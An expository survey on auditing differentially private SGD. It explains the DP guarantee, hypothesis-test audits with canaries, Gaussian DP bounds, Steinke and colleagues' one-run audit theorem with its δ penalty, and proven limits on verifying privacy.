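# Efficient and tight privacy auditing of DP-SGD

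## What a privacy audit measures and why it is expensive

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a randomised algorithm's output can depend on any one person's record. Someone who sees the output therefore learns little about whether that record was included. Machine-learning engineers want this guarantee because an outsider can often tell from an ordinary trained model whether a given example was in its training data, and can sometimes recover the example itself.

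In a privacy audit, the auditor attacks an algorithm that carries a guarantee of this kind, measures how often the attack succeeds, and converts the success rate into a lower bound on the leakage. The guarantee is an upper bound that rests on a proof. If the proof is sound and the code matches it, the true leakage lies between the two bounds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025), a systematization of the field, distinguishes two uses of audits. One is to verify an implementation, where a lower bound above the claimed guarantee exposes a fault. The other is to estimate how much a correct implementation leaks to a realistic attacker, which can be much less than the proof allows.

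### The guarantee

Let M be a randomised algorithm, which privacy researchers call a mechanism, and let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets: one contains a single record that the other lacks. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the algorithm's randomness, while the datasets stay fixed. When ε and δ are both zero, the two output distributions are identical, so the record has no effect on them. At ε = 1 the record can make an outcome up to 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 8 nearly 3,000 times. The term δ allows rare outcomes to exceed this limit; Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, prefer δ to be smaller than one divided by the number of records. The privacy loss at a particular output is the logarithm of the ratio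 between its probabilities under the two datasets. Roughly, (ε, δ)-DP keeps the privacy loss below ε except with probability δ.

Some papers use a different definition of neighbours, in which D′ is D with one record replaced. A replacement is one removal plus one addition, so ε values under the two definitions are not comparable.

The discussion below relies mainly on two properties of the definition. Further computation on the output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again (post-processing). If several private algorithms run on the same data, their joint output is still private, with a larger ε (composition).

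The size of ε is a practical worry. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that by 2022 the best private classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, reached only 60% accuracy at a proven ε of about 1. Exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8, while non-private models exceed 99%. An ε of 8 corresponds to a factor of e^8, or about 3,000, which is hard to call protection. Much of the interest in measuring the true ε of such models comes from the hope that it is far smaller than the proven one.

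### DP-SGD, step by step

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The trainer repeatedly picks a batch of examples, computes for each one the gradient (the direction in which a change of the parameters raises the error on that example fastest), and moves the parameters the opposite way. Abadi and colleagues made each of these steps private, and their algorithm, DP-SGD, became the standard method for training neural networks privately. One step runs like this:

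1. The trainer draws a batch, including each of the N training examples independently with probability q. This is Poisson sampling.
2. For each example in the batch the trainer computes the gradient g and clips it: if its length exceeds a fixed norm C, the trainer scales it down to length C, and otherwise leaves it alone.
3. The trainer adds up the clipped gradients.
4. To every coordinate of the sum the trainer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC.
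5. The trainer divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size, multiplies it by the learning rate and subtracts it from the parameters.

Clipping caps any one example's contribution at C, and the noise is proportional to C. Sampling further protects privacy because most steps don't use a given example, and the attacker doesn't know which steps do.

Abadi and colleagues limit each example's influence during training, where clipping gives an exact cap, and then compute the total privacy loss over thousands of noisy steps. They rejected the simpler approach of training normally and adding noise once, to the final parameters, because nobody has a useful, tight description of how those parameters depend on the training data. Noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

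The ε this computation proves depends heavily on the method of accounting. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that adding the ε of every step gives totals far above 10,000 for accurate networks. An ε that large guarantees no meaningful privacy. Abadi and colleagues instead tracked the moments of the privacy loss. For batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, their method proves ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier composition theorem gave 9.34.

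The accounting is also the reason the proof assumes that every intermediate model is public. Each gradient depends on the current parameters, which depend on all the noisy updates so far. Composition therefore treats step t as a mechanism with two inputs, the dataset and everything the earlier steps released, and bounds the privacy loss of the whole sequence against an attacker who sees every update. By post-processing, the same bound covers the last model. A better bound for a trainer who publishes only the last model would require showing how much the later steps hide what the earlier ones revealed, and no general method for this exists for ordinary neural networks.

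### The audit as a hypothesis test

Differential privacy limits how well anyone can tell M(D) from M(D′). If an auditor can tell them apart better than a given ε allows, that ε is too small.

*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic protocol. The auditor fixes a dataset D and a canary, an example whose presence in the training data the auditor will try to detect. The auditor trains many models on D and many on D plus the canary, each with fresh randomness, and scores every model. A common score is the negative of the model's error on the canary, since a model that has memorised the canary makes little error on it. The auditor guesses that a model was trained on the canary if its score is above some threshold, and that it was not if the score is below.

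Two rates summarise the guesses. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the canary on which the auditor guesses "in". The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of models trained without it on which the auditor makes the same guess, wrongly. Now let S in the definition be the set of models that score above the threshold. The definition becomes TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and a rearrangement gives

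ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

An attack that catches half the canaries at a false-positive rate of 1% thus shows that ε is at least ln 50, or 3.9, if δ is negligible. Overall accuracy matters little. An attack that catches only 2% of canaries, but at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, gives a stronger bound of ε ≥ 5.3. Swapping the two datasets in the same argument gives a second bound, based on the false-negative rate, and the auditor may keep the larger of the two.

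The auditor can only estimate the true rates from a finite number of runs, and therefore replaces the FPR with an upper confidence limit and the TPR with a lower one. These limits usually come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution. For 95% confidence in the result, the auditor allows a 2.5% chance of error for each rate. The result is only a lower bound. A stronger attack might raise it, so a low value does not prove that an algorithm is private.

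Many auditors try every threshold and report the one with the best bound, but they use the same scores to choose the threshold and to compute the confidence limits, which makes those limits unreliable. Dorseuil and colleagues simulated 10,000 audits at each of several settings of a simple noise mechanism whose true leakage they knew. With thresholds chosen this way, the "95%" lower bound exceeded the true leakage in up to 19.4% of audits. They then examined six published audits of DP-SGD and found the flaw in five. Valid methods lowered the bounds in those five by between 5% and 93%, with the largest drops at small ε. Part of the drop occurs because the corrections are quite conservative, so the published figures are still informative as estimates, but not as bounds at the stated confidence. Auditors can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on one half of the scores and computing the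 bound on the other half.

### The bill for a classic audit

Suppose the attack is superb: it catches every canary, and in n runs without the canary it never raises a false alarm. The FPR could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of n clean runs would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (3 being roughly the natural logarithm of 20). So the 95% upper limit on the FPR is about 3/n, and the auditor can certify at most

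ε ≥ ln(n / 3).

For ε = 8 this means n ≈ 3 × e⁸, or roughly 9,000 training runs. If the auditor splits the 5% over both error rates, the limit becomes 3.7/n and the audit needs about 11,000 runs, plus a few hundred with the canary to estimate the TPR. The number of runs grows exponentially with ε. With the 3/n limit, certifying ε = 4 takes about 160 runs and ε = 10 about 66,000.

Even 9,000 runs is a minimum. If the true ε is exactly 8, an attack that catches nearly every canary must raise a false alarm about once in 3,000 runs, so it has only about a 5% chance of raising none in 9,000. In 10,000 runs, the auditor would more typically see three false alarms and could then certify an ε of about 7.2. Most attacks also miss some canaries, and one that catches only a tenth of them needs ten times as many runs for the same bound.

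A mechanism that adds noise to a single number is easy to run many times, and early audits ran such mechanisms millions of times. Annamalai and colleagues report that better confidence intervals cut the number of runs to around a thousand, and that using several canaries per run cut it to a few hundred. Even a few hundred runs is infeasible for a large language model, because training a large model once can cost millions of dollars.

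### Trade-off curves and Gaussian DP

The calculation above assumes nothing about the algorithm, but an auditor of DP-SGD knows that the noise is Gaussian. Using this knowledge greatly reduces the number of runs needed and requires a more detailed description of privacy than a single (ε, δ) pair.

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) proposed describing a mechanism's privacy with a whole curve. For two output distributions P and Q, the trade-off function T(P, Q) gives the lowest false-negative rate that any test can reach at each false-positive rate α. A mechanism is f-DP if its trade-off function is never below the curve f for any pair of neighbouring datasets. Higher curves mean better privacy, and the highest, f(α) = 1 − α, corresponds to guessing without looking at the output. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) explains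 that every mechanism has such a curve, and that the curve is equivalent to the full set of (ε, δ(ε)) guarantees, one for each ε. A single (ε, δ) pair corresponds to a curve made of straight segments, which for most mechanisms touches the true curve at a couple of points and lies below it everywhere else.

One family of curves suits Gaussian noise. A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian DP (μ-GDP) if telling its outputs on neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling a draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 from a draw from one with mean μ and the same variance. The curve is

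G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates at 0.07, and at μ = 6 both can be as low as 0.001. If one record can shift a statistic by at most s, then adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation s/μ gives μ-GDP exactly, with nothing lost in the description. Composition is simple as well: two mechanisms with parameters μ₁ and μ₂ together satisfy GDP with parameter √(μ₁² + μ₂²). To return to the familiar parameters, one uses

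δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

With μ-GDP, an auditor can get a stronger bound from the same error rates. If ᾱ and β̄ are upper confidence limits on the false-positive and false-negative rates, the bound is μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − ᾱ) − Φ⁻¹(β̄). Suppose the attack makes no mistakes in 1,000 runs with the canary and 1,000 without. The formula from the previous section gives only ε ≥ 5.6, while the μ-GDP formula gives μ ≥ 5.4, which corresponds to an ε of about 36 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The bounds differ because (ε, δ)-DP depends on very rare outcomes, which the auditor must observe directly, whereas an auditor who knows that a distribution is Gaussian can infer its tails from its middle. When Nasr and colleagues audited DP-SGD on a worst-case dataset with every update visible, the direct (ε, δ) method needed 100 million observations to match the proven bound, while the Gaussian method needed 1,000.

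Converting μ to ε is valid only if the mechanism's true curve has the Gaussian shape, and DP-SGD's curve is not exactly Gaussian when batches are sampled at random. In that case, Nasr and colleagues compute the curve numerically, while other auditors keep the Gaussian formula as an approximation. Modi and colleagues construct counterexamples and warn that this approximation can inflate the bound.

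### Efficient, end-to-end, tight

Annamalai and colleagues searched a research database in January 2025 and found 179 papers that mention auditing or similar terms. After following up the references in those papers, they kept 45 papers that estimate or verify DP guarantees by experiment. They judge these 45 papers by three properties.

An audit is efficient if it runs the algorithm only a few times, typically once or twice. It is end-to-end if it supplies inputs to the unmodified algorithm and looks only at the final output. This matters for verification because an auditor who rewrites part of the code, or feeds values into the middle of it, may bypass the lines that contain the fault. An audit is tight if its lower bound is close to the proven upper bound. Annamalai and colleagues define tightness against the true leakage, but nobody knows the true leakage of DP-SGD on a real network, so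 in practice everyone compares with the proven bound. A loose audit detects faults poorly. If the audit of a correct implementation certifies only half the proven ε, a bug that increases the leakage by half will go undetected.

Some audits of simple mechanisms, such as a single addition of Gaussian noise, have all three properties, but the survey found no such audit for DP-SGD. How close an audit comes to having all three depends heavily on its threat model, which defines what the auditor may insert and see.

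With a sample canary, the auditor controls only one training example. With a gradient canary, the auditor chooses that example's gradient directly at each step, which requires changing the training code. The gradient might be zero everywhere except for one coordinate of size C, so that it stands out against the other gradients. With a dataset canary, the auditor controls the entire dataset; in an extreme case, the dataset contains only the canary or is empty. The auditor may see every intermediate model or only the final one. The definition of DP allows for all of these adversaries. The table gives the number of works that Annamalai and colleagues list for each combination; some works appear in several cells.

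| The auditor sees | Sample canary | Gradient canary | Dataset canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intermediate models | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Final model only | 12 | 1 | 3 |

Most work has studied the weakest adversary, who inserts a sample canary and sees only the final model. Many papers call this setting "black-box", and it is the only one that Annamalai and colleagues count as end-to-end for DP-SGD. Audits in this setting also remain the furthest from tight. The one exception in the survey is for logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural network. Most tight results come from auditors who can see everything and insert any canary. The survey lists one work for each of the two settings slightly stronger than black-box, but it omits at least one attempt by Nasr and colleagues, who also tested sample canaries with all updates visible. Annamalai and colleagues recommend targeting these two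 settings next.

### Three ways to look loose

If an audit of a model with a proven ε of 8 returns 3, the model may leak less than the theory predicts, or the attack may have been weak because the canary hardly stood out or the score captured little of its effect. An earlier study concluded that leakage depends on the dataset, but Nasr and colleagues attribute most of that finding to attacks weaker than the DP threat model permits. Their own stronger attack came close to the proven ε on a range of datasets.

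Even when the attack is strong, an audit can underestimate leakage because of how it converts the attack's error rates into ε. Nasr and colleagues show this with a Gaussian mechanism that has ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They consider an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.23 and the lowest false-negative rate that the mechanism allows at that point. Even with unlimited runs, the (ε, δ) formula returns only 0.3, while the Gaussian formula recovers the full leakage from the same error rates. According to *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026), earlier single-run methods also lose information by reducing each canary's score to a yes-or-no guess.

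The proven bound may be too high. In the accounting example above, the proven ε for the same training run fell from 9.34 to 1.26 when a better theorem replaced the first, so a lower bound of 1.2 would have seemed very loose before the change even though it was nearly tight. Tight accounting now exists for Poisson sampling, but many engineers instead shuffle the data and cut it into batches because this is faster, and shuffling still has no tight guarantee under the usual notions of neighbours. The proven bound also assumes that intermediate models are public, which can widen the gap between the two bounds when the trainer keeps those models secret.

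The proven bound can also understate the privacy loss. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the usual proof analyses the noisy sum of gradients, while real code divides that sum by the expected or actual batch size. If adding one record to the dataset changes this divisor, it also changes the scale of the noise in the update. Each coordinate reveals only a little about that change, but an attacker can combine the evidence from a network's many coordinates. In some settings, by their analysis, an attacker who misses half the canaries can have a false-positive rate below 0.2, although the standard guarantee puts it above 0.4. Fixing the divisor in advance, independently of the data, avoids the problem because dividing by a constant is post-processing. If the divisor does depend on the data, an audit estimate that matches the proven ε may still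 be lower than the actual privacy loss.

By 2025, Nasr and colleagues had matched the proven bound with two training runs, but they tested the steps separately and composed the results mathematically, so Annamalai and colleagues regard theirs as an audit of a single step. One-run audits of the whole algorithm, which insert many canaries at once and guess which of them went in, reached at best an ε of about 4.5 against a proven 8, even with gradient canaries and access to every intermediate model. Theorists had also proved limits on what one run can reveal about some mechanisms, but whether those limits constrain DP-SGD is disputed. Annamalai and colleagues thought that they do not particularly restrict it, and left open whether an audit of DP-SGD can be both efficient and tight.

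## How one training run can replace many

An auditor can save training runs by inserting several canaries into each run and testing for all of them, but a naive version of this fails for two reasons. First, if the auditor compares a model trained with K canaries to a model trained with none, the two datasets differ in K records, and differential privacy then limits the ratio of probabilities only to e^(Kε), a weakening known as group privacy. With 16 canaries and ε = 1, the permitted ratio is nearly nine million, so even a blatant leak would fall within the limit. Second, the usual confidence limits assume independent trials, but the K tests on one model are dependent because they share the same noise and training history. In the worst case, a thousand tests on one model provide no more information than one.

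### Several canaries, a few hundred runs

Pillutla, McMahan and colleagues (2023) dealt with both problems in *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML*, although their method still needs many runs. The auditor draws K canaries at random from a single distribution, then trains one model with all K and another with K − 1. The two datasets differ in one record, so the audit does not need group privacy. Because the canaries share a distribution, it makes no difference which one the auditor leaves out, and the first model yields K tests of a canary that was present. To test absent canaries, the auditor draws a fresh batch and tests the second model on each one. With fixed canaries, the auditor would have to train a separate model for each canary left out.

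The standard definition of DP compares fixed datasets, so Pillutla and colleagues first prove that a version with random datasets and random tests is equivalent to it. They then use repeated runs to measure how strongly the K tests are correlated. The weaker the correlation, the narrower the confidence interval. n runs with K canaries can be almost as informative as nK runs with one canary if the tests are nearly uncorrelated, but the extra canaries add nothing if the tests are fully correlated. Because measuring the correlation takes repeated runs, this approach cannot work with a single run.

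When Pillutla and colleagues audited a sum with Gaussian noise, their method needed 4,096 trials to reach a lower bound of 0.85, while a single-canary audit needed 65,536. The savings were smaller on linear models and small neural networks trained with DP-SGD, where the auditor inserted 16 canaries and saw only the final model. On average, the number of trials fell by a factor of 2.3 when the canaries were altered training examples and 3.0 when they were random gradients. In one case, it fell from 1,000 to about 302. Adding canaries narrows the confidence intervals, but it eventually lowers the bound because each canary's random contribution interferes with detecting the others. To balance these effects, Pillutla and colleagues recommend using about √n canaries for n trials.

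### A shortcut without a proof

Other researchers had already gone further and ignored the dependence. Malek, Mironov and colleagues (2021), in *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy*, studied algorithms that protect only the labels of the training examples. They trained one model on a dataset in which they had changed 1,000 labels to wrong ones, whereas earlier audits had repeated an experiment about 1,000 times. For each altered example, the attacker received two wrong labels, one of which was in the training data, and guessed which one it was only if the model's confidence in one of the two exceeded 99%. The share of correct guesses gave an estimate of ε.

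The shortcut made it possible to run comparisons that would otherwise have required too many training runs. On CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, Malek and colleagues compared two algorithms at similar accuracy. The first had a proven ε of 715 and the second 6.3, a far stronger guarantee. Yet the first leaked less under this attack, which gave intervals of 0.4 to 1.0 for the first and 2.8 to 3.5 for the second.

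In *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022) extended the shortcut to full differential privacy, which protects the whole example. They took 10, 100 or 1,000 guesses from each trained model and compared the results with taking one guess per model. On text and image classifiers trained with DP, they could reduce the number of models by up to two orders of magnitude and still get faithful estimates. This is good evidence that the dependence between guesses from the same model was mild in those experiments, but it gives no assurance that it will be mild for other algorithms, especially faulty ones.

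### The one-run algorithm

The missing proof came from Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses m canaries and flips a fair coin for each. Heads puts the canary into the training data, and tails leaves it out. Any other training examples always go in.
2. The trainer runs the algorithm once on the resulting dataset.
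3. The auditor gives every canary a score that should be higher if the canary was in the data.
4. The auditor guesses "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and abstains on the rest.
5. The auditor compares the r guesses with the coins and counts the correct ones, W.

The canaries that stay out do the job of the runs without a canary in a classic audit.

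The theorem places no condition on the score, so a poor score weakens the bound but never makes it invalid. An auditor who sees only the final model can use the same error-based score as in a classic audit. An auditor with access to every intermediate model can measure how well each update lines up with the canary's clipped gradient and add up the results.

To get the strongest result, an auditor would flip a coin for every training example to decide whether to include it. In practice m, the number of examples randomized this way, is usually smaller, because the trainer also wants a useful model and scoring every example can take a lot of compute. Random inclusion also makes the size of the dataset random. Where that is a problem, the auditor can prepare m pairs of examples and flip a coin to choose which member of each pair to include. The audit then tests the definition of DP in which neighbouring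 datasets differ by the replacement of one example.

### The theorem and why it holds

Suppose first that δ = 0. If the algorithm is ε-DP, Steinke and colleagues prove that for every number v

Pr[W ≥ v] ≤ Pr[B ≥ v], where B ~ Binomial(r, p) and p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

The auditor is no more likely to get v or more guesses correct than someone who tosses r independent biased coins, each of which comes up "correct" with probability p. The value of p is 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 98.2% at ε = 4. If the observed number of correct guesses would be very unlikely under some ε, the auditor can reject that ε. The 95% lower bound on ε is the value at which the probability of v or more correct tosses reaches 5%.

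The proof takes the coins one at a time. Fix the algorithm's output and the results of the first i − 1 coins, and consider coin i. Before the run, "in" and "out" were equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the output equal the ratio

Pr[output | canary i in, earlier coins] / Pr[output | canary i out, earlier coins].

The later coins are still random and follow the same distribution in the numerator and the denominator. Only one record differs between the two, so differential privacy keeps the ratio between e^(−ε) and e^ε. Any guess the auditor makes is therefore correct with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

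The chance that the next guess is correct is at most p however the earlier guesses turned out, so the guesses can depend on each other through the shared model. By induction, the number of correct guesses is stochastically no larger than the number of successes in r independent trials that each succeed with probability p. The argument doesn't need group privacy because it changes only one record at a time. But the coins must be independent. If the auditor had included canaries in groups, knowing one coin would reveal others, and the prior odds for coin i would no longer be even.

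The argument belongs to research on generalisation, which showed that a differentially private algorithm cannot fit its sample much more closely than the population the sample was drawn from. Those earlier theorems were too loose for audits. According to Steinke and colleagues, even the sharpest gave no information once ε reached ln 2 (about 0.7).

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 guesses and 900 are correct. An accuracy of p = 0.9 gives e^ε = 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the point estimate is ε = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. The auditor must also allow for luck. A binomial variable with 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of 900 or more successes when p is about 0.883, so the 95% confidence lower bound on ε is ln(0.883/0.117) ≈ 2.02.

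With fewer guesses, luck accounts for more of the result. In an example from Steinke and colleagues, 75 of 100 guesses are correct, which gives a point estimate for ε of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 but a 95% lower bound of only 0.70.

If all r guesses are correct, the bound is close to ln(r/3). This is the formula for n flawless runs of a classic audit, with guesses in place of runs. Certifying ε = 8 still takes about 9,000 perfect observations, but the auditor can now collect them from one trained model. The number of canaries needed grows exponentially with ε, as the number of runs did in the classic audit. Adding canaries takes far less compute than adding runs, as long as one model can absorb thousands of them and their effects remain distinguishable.

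### The price of δ

DP-SGD satisfies the guarantee only with δ above zero, which complicates the proof because some outputs can reveal a coin completely, and the limit p fails for those outputs. They are rare, and Steinke and colleagues show that the expected number of canaries affected is at most 2mδ. But the definition of DP allows many of these failures to occur in the same run. An average of two could mean two in every run, or forty in one run out of twenty. At 95% confidence, the auditor has to allow for the second case.

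The full theorem therefore has an extra term:

Pr[W ≥ v] ≤ Pr[B ≥ v] + 2mδ · max over i of (1/i) · Pr[v − i ≤ B < v].

Here i is the number of correct guesses that the failures add at once. If the average number of failures is 2mδ, the probability that i of them occur together is at most 2mδ/i. They change the outcome only if the auditor would have been within i correct guesses of v without them.

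The penalty depends on m, the number of canaries assigned a coin flip, and not only on r, the number of guesses. This is because an algorithm could reveal any of the m coin flips, and an auditor could guess only those and abstain on the rest. The table applies the formula to two outcomes at δ = 10⁻⁵ and 95% confidence, and its first row gives the bound for δ = 0.

| Canaries (m) | 900 of 1,000 guesses correct | 1,000 of 1,005 guesses correct |
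|---|---|---|
| Any number, δ = 0 | 2.02 | 4.55 |
| 10,000 | 2.01 | 4.48 |
| 100,000 | 1.92 | 3.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.16 | 0.56 |

The penalty is negligible when 2mδ is well below one. At 100,000 canaries, 2mδ equals two, and the size of the penalty depends on how accurate the guesses are. With 100 wrong guesses, allowing for a few dozen suspect successes hardly changes the estimate. With only five wrong guesses, the same allowance lowers the estimate of ε by more than one, because the evidence for a high ε rests entirely on how few errors there are. The penalty is therefore largest where auditors most need a strong result. At a million canaries, the bound is nearly useless in both cases.

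Choosing a smaller δ reduces the penalty but doesn't solve the problem. The proven ε of an algorithm with Gaussian noise rises as δ falls, so the audit has to reach a higher value.

Steinke and colleagues argue that there is little room to improve the theorem, and they illustrate the problem with an algorithm that picks r canaries at random and reports a noisy version of their coins. In a small share of runs, it also reveals some of the coins without noise. With 100,000 canaries, 1,000 guesses and δ = 10⁻⁵, it could reveal about 20 of the 1,000 coins in one run out of 20 and none in the others. Any single coin is then revealed with probability 10⁻⁵, which the definition allows. They call this algorithm pathological and don't expect real training to behave this way, but they see no obvious general way to rule it out, because the privacy losses of canaries in the same run depend on one another.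 An auditor who wants to avoid the penalty has to assume something more specific about the algorithm.

### Why an auditor abstains

The theorem converts accuracy into ε, so it can give a much weaker bound than a classic audit when the auditor can't abstain. The earlier attack, with a true-positive rate of 2% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, gives ε ≥ ln 200 ≈ 5.3 in a classic audit. In a one-run audit without abstention, it would be right on only 51% of the canaries, which corresponds to an ε of 0.04.

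The auditor can recover the lost evidence by abstaining on most canaries. Suppose there are 100,000 canaries and half of them are in the data. The auditor guesses "in" only for those above the attack's threshold, which are about 1,000 of the included canaries and 5 of the excluded ones. These 1,005 guesses are 99.5% accurate, and the point estimate is again ln 200. The certified bound at δ = 10⁻⁵ is 3.35 (the second outcome in the table), which is lower than the point estimate but far above the 0.04 from guessing on every canary.

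The auditor must choose how many guesses to make. The most extreme scores give the most accurate guesses, but making only a few guesses leaves more room for luck, and making many includes canaries about which the output reveals little. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers in their experiments and reported the best result, which they acknowledge lowers the true confidence. This is a form of the selection bias that Dorseuil and colleagues found in classic audits. A variant of the theorem lets the auditor use the scores to choose the number of guesses, as long as the auditor does not look at the coins when choosing.

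### Randomised response as the worst case

For δ = 0, no better general bound is possible, because randomised response attains the theorem's bound exactly. Randomised response is a survey technique for embarrassing questions in which each respondent gives the true answer with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise. Its local form does this separately for every record. Applied to the auditor's coins with p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1), it is exactly ε-DP. The best guess for each coin is the reported answer, which is correct with probability p independently of the others, so W follows the binomial distribution in the theorem.

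Steinke and colleagues obtain a lower bound of 3.87 at ε = 4 from 10,000 guesses, of which the expected 98.2% are correct. The remaining gap between 3.87 and 4 is sampling error and shrinks as the number of guesses grows. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method to canaries with c possible values rather than two. Randomised response then guesses correctly with probability e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε), which is again exactly the limit in the corresponding theorem.

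In randomised response, every output has the maximum privacy loss for every record. Most algorithms reach the maximum only for some outputs, so the auditor's typical guess is correct with probability less than p. The conversion must hold for every ε-DP algorithm, including the leakiest, so it treats the count of correct guesses as if randomised response had produced it. It therefore underestimates ε for most other algorithms.

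How pessimistic the bound is depends partly on whether the auditor abstains on uncertain coins. Suppose an algorithm represents each coin as +1 or −1 and adds Laplace noise scaled to give ε = 2. An auditor who guesses every coin from the sign of the output is right 81.6% of the time in the long run, which corresponds to an ε of only 1.49. But for about 57% of the coins, the output falls outside the interval from −1 to +1, where the privacy loss is exactly 2. An auditor who guesses only on those coins is right 88.1% of the time, and the bound approaches the true ε of 2.

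*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) proves a general version of this for δ = 0. An algorithm is local if it processes each record separately and outputs the results side by side. As the number of canaries grows, the one-run bound with abstention approaches the true ε for every local algorithm, not only randomised response, because even a rare kind of output will eventually occur for many canaries. The result does not cover DP-SGD, which adds the canaries' gradients together and uses Gaussian noise. With Gaussian noise the privacy loss has no maximum, so δ cannot be zero, and the one-run bound falls well short of the true ε even when each canary receives its own noise.

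### Validity and tightness

An audit is valid if its lower bound exceeds the true ε no more often than the stated confidence allows. At 95% confidence, the randomness in the coins and the algorithm's noise may produce too high a bound in at most one audit in 20. Steinke and colleagues proved that their audit is valid for every algorithm, choice of canaries and score. The earlier shortcut had no such guarantee, however well it performed in experiments.

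Validity alone is a weak requirement, since an auditor who always reports a lower bound of zero, without looking at the model, is valid. Keinan and colleagues define an audit as asymptotically tight for an algorithm if some choice of canaries and guesses makes the bound approach the true ε as the number of guesses grows. Classic audits with unlimited runs are valid and asymptotically tight for every algorithm, while one-run audits are valid for every algorithm but asymptotically tight for only some.

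More guesses reduce sampling error, but they cannot close a gap caused by the algorithm's structure. With too few guesses, even an audit of randomised response can be unreliable.

In the synthetic test in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025), the auditor had a million examples with randomised labels but guessed on only 0.1% of them. At small values of ε, the reported bound exceeded the true one. The paper attributes this to the high variance of so few guesses, and making more guesses corrected the error.

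## What has been proved about the limits of auditing

Theorists have proved two kinds of limits on auditing. The first kind applies when the auditor knows nothing about a program, and establishing that it is private may take more runs or computing time than is practical. These limits are far more severe than the second kind, but they have little bearing on an algorithm like DP-SGD, whose workings are public. The second kind applies to audits that use the output of a single run, which may not be enough to determine ε even if the auditor knows every detail of the program and has unlimited computing power. These limits do apply to DP-SGD, and researchers disagree about how much they restrict audits of it.

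### Checking an unknown program

*Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) considers an auditor who can run an unknown program on any dataset as often as desired. With probability at least 2/3, the auditor must accept the program if it has the claimed privacy and reject it if its privacy parameters miss the claim by more than a tolerance α.

For δ = 0, no finite number of runs is enough for an audit. The proof compares two programs that almost always give the same answer and very rarely give another. In the correct program, the rare answer has probability e^(−A) on one dataset and e^(−A−ε) on its neighbour, so the ratio is exactly e^ε. In the faulty program, the first probability drops to e^(−2A), which raises the privacy loss to A − ε. With A = 20 and ε = 1, the faulty program has a privacy loss of 19, but the rare answer appears at most about twice in a billion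 runs of either program. Telling the two apart takes on the order of e^A/A runs, and A can be arbitrarily large.

When δ is positive, a finite number of runs is enough, because sufficiently rare outputs can be ignored. But the number of runs must still grow almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, and at least as fast as 1/α², where α is now the tolerance in δ. Distinguishing a δ of 10⁻⁸ from one twice as large therefore takes around 10¹⁶ runs. The number of possible outputs is an even bigger obstacle, since a network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 of them. If the program's owner supplies a full description of the output distributions, which the auditor need not trust, the number of runs needed grows only with the square root of the number of possible outputs, but this does not help for a neural network.

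Gilbert and McMillan also prove that verifying privacy requires at least as many outputs per dataset as breaking it. Suppose a tester needs r outputs per dataset. Take any program that the tester should reject, and let D and D′ be the neighbouring datasets on which it leaks most. An attacker who receives r outputs, all from D or all from D′, can generate r more from D and give both batches to the tester. If the received outputs came from D, the two batches have the same distribution and the tester will probably accept. If they came from D′, it will probably reject. The attacker can therefore use the tester's answer to infer which dataset was used.

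Verifying differential privacy is hard in general, even with the source code. Gaboardi, Nissim and Purser (2019), in *The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs as Differentially Private*, note that no algorithm can decide differential privacy for all programs, so they studied loop-free programs that use only true-or-false variables and coin flips. To refute ε-DP for such a program, one can choose two neighbouring inputs and an output, then count the coin-flip settings that produce that output on each input. A program with m coin flips has 2^m settings, and theorists believe that counting solutions is much harder than finding one.

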